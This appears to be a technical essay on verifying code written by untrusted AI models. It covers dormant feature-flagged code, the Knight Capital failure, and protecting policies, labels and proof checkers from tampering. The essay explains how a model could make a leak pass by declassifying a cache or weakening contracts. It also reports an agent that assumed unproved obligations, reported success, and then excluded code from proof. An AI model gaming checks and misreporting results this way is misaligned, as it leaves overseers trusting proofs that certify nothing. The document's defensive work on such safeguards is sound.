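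Proving dormant code safe is also put off until the code is activated. The author of B can merge it with a trivial proof, and whoever turns on metrics may then have to prove that B is safe. A certificate that already covers all permitted configurations avoids this, because the gate only has to confirm that the new configuration is one of them.

When a policy protects something as valuable as a signing key, the safest default is to treat flag values as unknown and reject code that could leak it when the code arrives. If this causes a false alarm because two flags can never be on together, the project can add that constraint to the feature model and check every activation against it.

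### Watching for the missing condition

Some dormant violations need only one more condition to become active. In Spera's closure framework, the *closure boundary* is the set of rules (hyperedges) S → T that lack exactly one condition, meaning |S ∖ C| = 1, where C is the closure.

Spera uses this boundary to find capabilities that an agent could safely acquire next. A repository's maintainers can use it as a watch list by keeping only the missing conditions that would lead to a violation. To find them, they add each missing condition separately, recompute the closure, and check it for a forbidden node.

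Suppose the signing service has merged A without a flag and B behind metrics. The relevant rule is

{key in cache, metrics on} → {key in report}.

Only the second condition is missing. Adding that condition would put the key into the report and then send the report over the network. The project therefore puts metrics on the watch list and can warn anyone who tries to turn metrics on, well before change C arrives.

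The list misses rules that lack two conditions. Suppose A is behind the flag caching, and both caching and metrics are off. The rule above now lacks both of its conditions, so it isn't on the boundary. Another rule, {key, caching on} → {key in cache}, lacks only one, but turning on caching alone leaks nothing. The watch list is therefore empty, although turning on both flags would send the key to the network. Metrics will appear on the list if the project turns on caching first and recomputes it, but the project gets no warning from the list if a single configuration change turns on both flags.

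This example disproves Spera's lemma that every capability an agent can safely add is the missing condition of some rule on the boundary. Turning on metrics alone is safe, yet the only rule that uses it lacks two conditions. Spera correctly notes in the proof that adding a capability enlarges the closure, but then assumes that a rule must have fired. The closure may have grown only by the added capability itself. An empty watch list is therefore not evidence of safety.

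A project could extend the list by testing pairs of flags. If all of GitLab's 403 flags were off, there would be 81,003 pairs to test, which is feasible when each test is a quick search. Groups of three would require about 10.8 million tests. The variability-aware search finds conditions such as caching ∧ metrics directly, however many flags they involve.

### Knight Capital in 2012

On August 1, 2012, a reused flag activated old code at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, and cost the company over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges without admitting or denying the findings.

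Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. Its Power Peg feature counted the shares already traded and stopped sending orders once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where other code could still call it. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the router's code. Power Peg could then no longer detect when an order was complete, but Knight did not retest it.

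In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a trading program at the New York Stock Exchange and reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. It intended to delete Power Peg in the same release. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody reviewed the deployment. When the program began, orders arrived with the flag set. Seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades.

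A suitable policy would have forbidden the router to send more orders for a customer order it had already filled. Different certificates could have stopped the failure at different points.

A ban on unused code would have required Knight to remove Power Peg in 2003. With Power Peg still in the code, a whole-program check that treated the flag as unknown would have rejected the 2005 change, because with the flag on, the router could keep sending orders after filling the customer's order. A check of only the moved lines could have passed the change, since the moved function still counted correctly. A whole-program check that assumed the flag was off would also have passed it, because Power Peg could not run.

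The 2012 release could have had a valid certificate because the new program no longer contained Power Peg, but the eighth server was running a different program. If each server had checked the new release's certificate against its own code before accepting orders, as a consumer does in proof-carrying code, the eighth would not have started. The SEC points to a simpler safeguard, a written procedure for double-checking the deployment, which could have revealed the missed server.

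Putting the configuration in the certificate would have helped only if the configuration included the incoming orders, because the flag arrived with them. The old program's certificate would have had to include the assumption that no order sets the flag, and the server would have had to reject any order that did. Before the market opened that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them.

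Knight then tried to undo the release by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. This made the failure worse, because further orders with the flag set activated Power Peg on those servers too. The old program had been harmless only while nobody set the flag, so a certificate that assumed the flag was unset would not have permitted the rollback while flagged orders were still arriving.

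## Protecting the policy, the labels and the checker from the changes they judge

The policy, the labels on variables and the checker's settings are often stored in the same repository as the code. If an untrusted model can edit them, it can obtain a valid whole-codebase certificate for a program that leaks. The proof is correct, but it only shows that the program satisfies a weaker policy than the one the maintainers intended.

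### A label that makes the leak legal

Suppose the signing service has merged change A, so its certificate is the closed set {key, sign, cache}. The checker rejects change B because its edge cache→report leaves the set. The model then resubmits B with one more line, which marks the cache as declassified. The checker has to let data leave the set at declassified nodes, or the service could not publish signatures, so its second condition reads:

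For every edge x→y, if x is in C and x is not declassified, then y is in C.

The set {key, sign, cache} now meets all three conditions. It contains key, it excludes send, and its only outgoing edge starts at the cache, which is exempt. The program still has the path key→cache→report→send, so the service sends its signing key to the network even though the certificate is valid. A nightly full check doesn't catch this, because it reads the same label.

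Write-protecting the labels stops this edit, but a model can also exploit a label that already exists. Suppose a person declassified the cache when it held only finished signatures. If change A later copies the key into the cache, the old permission covers the key too. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) describes this as laundering secrets through an existing declassification. The defense is *robust declassification*, which requires that an attacker influence neither the data a program declassifies nor the decision to declassify it. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) expresses this as a requirement that two runs with different attacks produce the same declassifications.

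In *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, Askarov and Myers (2011) give an example in which an attacker controls when a service releases data. The service holds back new data until an embargo ends, but it checks the embargo time against an untrusted time supplied by the requester. The requester can get the data early, without anyone editing the policy, by supplying a time after the embargo ends.

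In the signing service, the permission should therefore cover one value at one point in the code, such as the output of the signing routine, rather than a storage location that any change can write to. If the model also writes the signing routine, it could return the key in place of a signature, so someone has to prove, or confirm by review, that the routine computes what the permission describes. Robust declassification doesn't replace that step. Askarov and Myers assume that the attacker's code neither reveals secrets by itself nor modifies trusted variables, so a separate check has to ensure that the model's code does neither.

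### Other ways to change what is proved

A model can weaken a contract instead of a label. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with rewards from a program verifier and had to guard against two ways of doing this. A model can loosen what a function guarantees until it is trivial, or narrow the inputs the function must handle until the difficult ones are gone. If the function is internal, the checker would detect the narrowed inputs when it checks the callers. A function that receives requests from the network has no callers to check, so a contract that assumes well-formed requests leaves malformed ones uncovered. A model can weaken a contract without any intent to deceive, as the xv6 agents did when they weakened specifications just to make their proofs easier.

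A new axiom has a wider effect, because any proof can use it. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* warns that axioms that are false or contradict one another undermine the foundations of proofs.

Contradictory assumptions inside the theorem can do similar damage without an added axiom. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives a minimal example, a theorem that assumes a number x satisfies both x < 0 and x > 0. No number does, so the theorem holds whatever it concludes. In a large specification, the contradictory assumptions may be in different files. A theorem can also be vacuous without a contradiction, like the proofs about code that never runs. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces automatic detection of vacuity to work by Beer and colleagues in 2001 and notes that commercial model checkers now commonly include it.

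The checker's settings may list the files to skip, the sources and sinks, and the permitted axioms. Skipping a file means assuming it is safe. The repository's history isn't a reliable record of the original settings. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student projects written with agents, warns that an agent can write backdated specifications and rewrite the history. It recommends a source of truth outside the repository, such as the hosting platform's activity log.

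### Safeguards at the merge gate

The first safeguard is to store the policy, the labels, the list of permitted axioms and the checker's settings where the model has no write access. The gate reads them from there and ignores any copies in the submitted change. The model can still write contracts for its internal functions, because these are only steps toward the top-level theorem, and if a contract is too weak, the theorem's proof fails. The theorem's statement and every definition it uses have to be protected too.

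Lean's official guide, The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, classes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious. Lean can run arbitrary code while it builds a proof, so a malicious proof could attack the machine that checks it. For high-risk cases, the guide recommends a tool called comparator, which works as follows:

1. A person writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file.
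2. The tool builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and exports the result.
3. Outside the sandbox, the tool replays the proof with Lean's own kernel, an independent checker, or both.
4. It confirms that the proved statement matches the one in the trusted file.

The project still has to trust Lean's logic, the sandbox, the comparison tool and the statement in the file. It also has to assume that no single bug affects all the checkers it uses.

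Ma and colleagues use a similar comparison during training, and its result overrides the verifier's. A program that verifies with its specification intact scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1. A program that verifies only because the model changed the specification scores between −1 and 0, and one that assumes what it should prove scores −2 or less. A merge gate can reject the last two kinds.

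At every merge, the gate should also check the top-level theorem for unapproved axioms like the one in the xv6 proof. Lean has a command that lists a theorem's axioms, including those it inherits from other theorems. An unfinished proof appears there as sorryAx. According to the guide, since version 4.29 Lean has also recorded a separate axiom for each calculation that its decide and bv_decide tactics run as compiled code without a kernel check. A project that uses another verifier needs an equivalent list of assumptions, unproved lemmas and skipped files.

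The third safeguard is to run the checker on a program it must reject, such as base + A + B for the signing service. If someone has declassified the cache, the checker will accept this program, and that result reveals that the policy has been weakened. The test can also reveal a fault in a new release of the graph extractor. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on a benchmark that adds formal specifications to 500 real software issues. For each issue, the code from before the fix must fail verification. The paper also changes one operator at a time in the correct code and requires a high share of the altered versions to fail.

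A fixed test program can miss a weakness elsewhere. If the model renames the cache to "store" and declassifies store, the checker still rejects the old test program, because that program's cache has no such label. The gate can avoid this by generating tests from the current version. It adds an edge from key to each node in turn and reports every case where a path to send exists but the checker accepts the program. Every reported case should be a declassification that the project has approved.

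Rejecting a bad program is weaker evidence that the assumptions are consistent when the verifier has to search for a proof, because it may fail to find one even if the assumptions contradict each other. The gate should also try to prove an obviously false statement from the assumptions. If it succeeds, the assumptions are contradictory.

Another method is to check which parts of the program and specification a proof used. *ProofPulse* (Silva, Martins and Mendes, 2026) describes a tool that does this for Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, by marking the parts the proof did not need. In one example, a method with an impossible precondition "proves" that 2 equals 3, and the tool shows that the proof never used the method's body. The tool can miss weak guarantees, because a proof can depend on every line of a program and still establish too little. On a benchmark of 252 verified programs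 written by language models and already graded by people, its more precise mode correctly flagged 13 programs for weak guarantees, with no false alarms, but missed another 21.

Finally, a change to the policy should go through its own review, separate from any code that needs it. Reading the new text may not be enough. One practitioner quoted in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) found specifications "harder to understand than the code". The effect is easier to judge, so the gate can check the current program and any pending changes under both the old and the new policy and show the reviewer what becomes legal. For the declassified cache, the reviewer would see the path key→cache→report→send.

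### ProofPatch: locks and lasting reviews

A theorem's meaning can change while its text stays the same. Suppose the top-level theorem reads "no public output depends on the key", and a change redefines "public output" to exclude reports. The theorem keeps every character, and its proof may still pass. *ProofPatch* addresses this problem in Lean by comparing statements after Lean has expanded their notation and filled in everything their authors left implicit. It offers four kinds of lock:

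- A *statement lock* fixes what a theorem states.
- A *definition lock* also fixes the body of a definition.
- A *trust lock* rejects anything that depends on an axiom outside an approved set.
- An *environment lock* fixes the versions of Lean, its libraries and the project files that the locked file imports.

The tool also records each reviewer's decision in a *receipt*, which stays valid only while everything the decision relied on stays the same. For a theorem or definition d, the receipt stores F(d), a hash of d's statement and, if d is a definition, its body. It also stores a second hash, R(d), which the tool computes from F(d) and the name and R-value of each project definition that d refers to. Because those R-values cover the definitions' own dependencies, a change to one definition alters R for everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly. The tool then sends the affected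 receipts back to the reviewers, unless Lean's kernel confirms that the old and new versions are equal by definition. The tool leaves proofs out of the hashes because the kernel checks them anyway.

In the tool's running example, a function called clamp moves a number into the range from lo to hi by computing max(lo, min(hi, x)). A patch changes this to min(hi, max(lo, x)). Both versions give the same result whenever lo ≤ hi, but for lo = 5, hi = 0 and x = 7 the result changes from 5 to 0. The proofs and the statement locks on the theorems all still pass. The definition lock on clamp blocks the patch, and six of the seven receipts go back for review, including some for theorems that don't mention clamp by name. In the signing service, a statement lock on the theorem would likewise fail to detect the new meaning of "public output", so the project has to lock that definition as well.

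*ProofPatch* reports a test on 229 pairs of consecutive revisions from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, with an invented review decision for each of 12,898 theorems. The tool sent 118 decisions back for another review. Comparing only the text of the theorem statements would have missed 78 of these, while a rule that sent back every theorem in each edited file would have returned all 12,898.

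The developers also ran a language model 344 times on proof tasks. In 200 of the runs, they first altered a theorem, usually making it false, then locked it and asked the model to prove it. The model returned a file with a changed statement or an unfinished proof 13 times, and the gate refused all 13. That is a small number of attempts by a single model, so the stronger reason to trust the gate is that it compares statements mechanically and doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

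Locking a statement does not ensure that it was right. ProofPatch helps reviewers by searching for counterexamples and for contradictory or unnecessary assumptions. On 1,527 statements with known labels, 88 to 96 percent of its warnings were correct, but it found only 5 to 8 percent of the statements that failed to express their intended meaning. If a project locks a policy that already declassifies the cache, the policy will continue to permit the leak.

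### Defects that the proofs did not cover

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote in SPARK, a form of the Ada language designed for proofs. The prover verified all 49,280 proof obligations, the claims it had to prove. For some basic routines, the proofs covered everything the code was meant to do. For most of the software, including all the network protocols, they ruled out only run-time errors such as overflow and out-of-bounds access.

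Some serious defects passed every proof. In the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent swapped the second and third of the four values that are hashed to derive encryption keys. The initial handshake succeeded, and the error appeared only when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. In FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on keys that should resist quantum computers, an encoder was correct only for the smallest set of parameters. Official test data for the larger sets exposed the defect. The proofs were valid, but no specification covered the behavior that was wrong. A certificate that the signing key never reaches the network would likewise not show that the signatures are correct.

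An agent also got around a weak check. When it could not prove some obligations, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. Philipp noticed this in review and added a rule against it to the agent's instructions. The agent then excluded code from proof in many places, which had the same effect. Philipp chose not to ban exclusions automatically, because some code, such as network socket handling, needs them. A list of approved exclusions, stored where the agent cannot edit it, would permit those uses and send every new one to a reviewer.

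Letting the model write the policy would make such gaps more likely. In SWE-Proof, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote specifications for the 500 issues, and only 56 percent of them passed an audit by other language models. That figure is an estimate, because the auditors can also make mistakes. The specifications that failed usually constrained only part of the required behavior. The model resolved 85.0 percent of the issues without a specification and 95.1 percent when given a correct one, but writing its own gave no improvement. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) argues that as agents get better at code and proofs, the bottleneck becomes turning what people want into the right specification.

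### Which program the theorem is about

A well-protected theorem can still concern a different program from the one that runs. The projects in SWE-Proof are written in Python, but the verifier checks a separate program that models the changed code, with assumed descriptions in place of the unchanged functions it calls. The guarantee has two conditions:

If the model program meets the specification, and the Python patch is equivalent to the model program, then the patch resolves the issue.

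The proof establishes only the first condition, and only if the assumed descriptions are correct. Ma and colleagues state that they assume the two versions are equivalent. For their reference solutions, they support this assumption by comparing the versions on at least 100,000 generated inputs and asking language models to look for differences.

In one task from the training study, a model has to submit a program for verification along with a patch to the real repository. The verifier checks only the program, and the project's tests check the patch. In one setup, before training, 84.4 percent of the programs passed verification but only 62.4 percent of the patches passed the tests, so in at least 22 percent of cases a verified program came with a patch that failed. A scheme of this kind could prove that a program modeling the signing service keeps the key secret, even though the deployed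 service sends it out.

Philipp's proofs concern source code, so they rely on a compiler that nobody has verified. He lists the other tools, the libraries and the test data among the things a user has to trust. A proof about the compiled binary, like the one for xv6, does not rely on the compiler being correct.

The 2024 compromise of XZ Utils, a compression package that most Linux distributions include, shows why files outside the source code matter. An attacker who had earned maintainer rights over about two years hid malicious code in files that looked like test data. The release archives contained a build script that differed from the public repository, and under certain conditions it inserted the hidden code into the compiled library. This gave the attacker a way into some systems through the SSH server. A proof about the library's C source code would not have covered the script or the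 test files.

A project can reduce this risk by building its releases itself, from the exact tree named in the certificate, and deploying only the result. It also has to pin the versions of its dependencies and compiler. Building the same tree on two independent machines and comparing the results can expose a compromised build machine, but not a malicious build script in the tree, because both machines would run it. Changes to build scripts therefore need the same separate review as changes to the policy.

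### An acceptance list

A project should not yet rely on the certificate if it cannot answer all of these questions about its certification scheme.

1. Can the author of a change edit the policy, the labels, the theorem's definitions or the checker's settings?
2. Which axioms, assumptions and skipped files does the top-level theorem depend on, and who approved each one?
3. Which known-bad programs did the checker reject at the last merge?
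4. Has anyone tried to derive a contradiction from the assumptions?
5. Who reviews a change to the policy, and can they see which behavior it would newly permit?
6. Which exact files and configuration does the theorem cover?
7. Did the project build the running program from those files, and what connects the two if the proof concerns a separate model?
8. Which harms does the policy leave out, such as leaks through timing, and what other check covers them?
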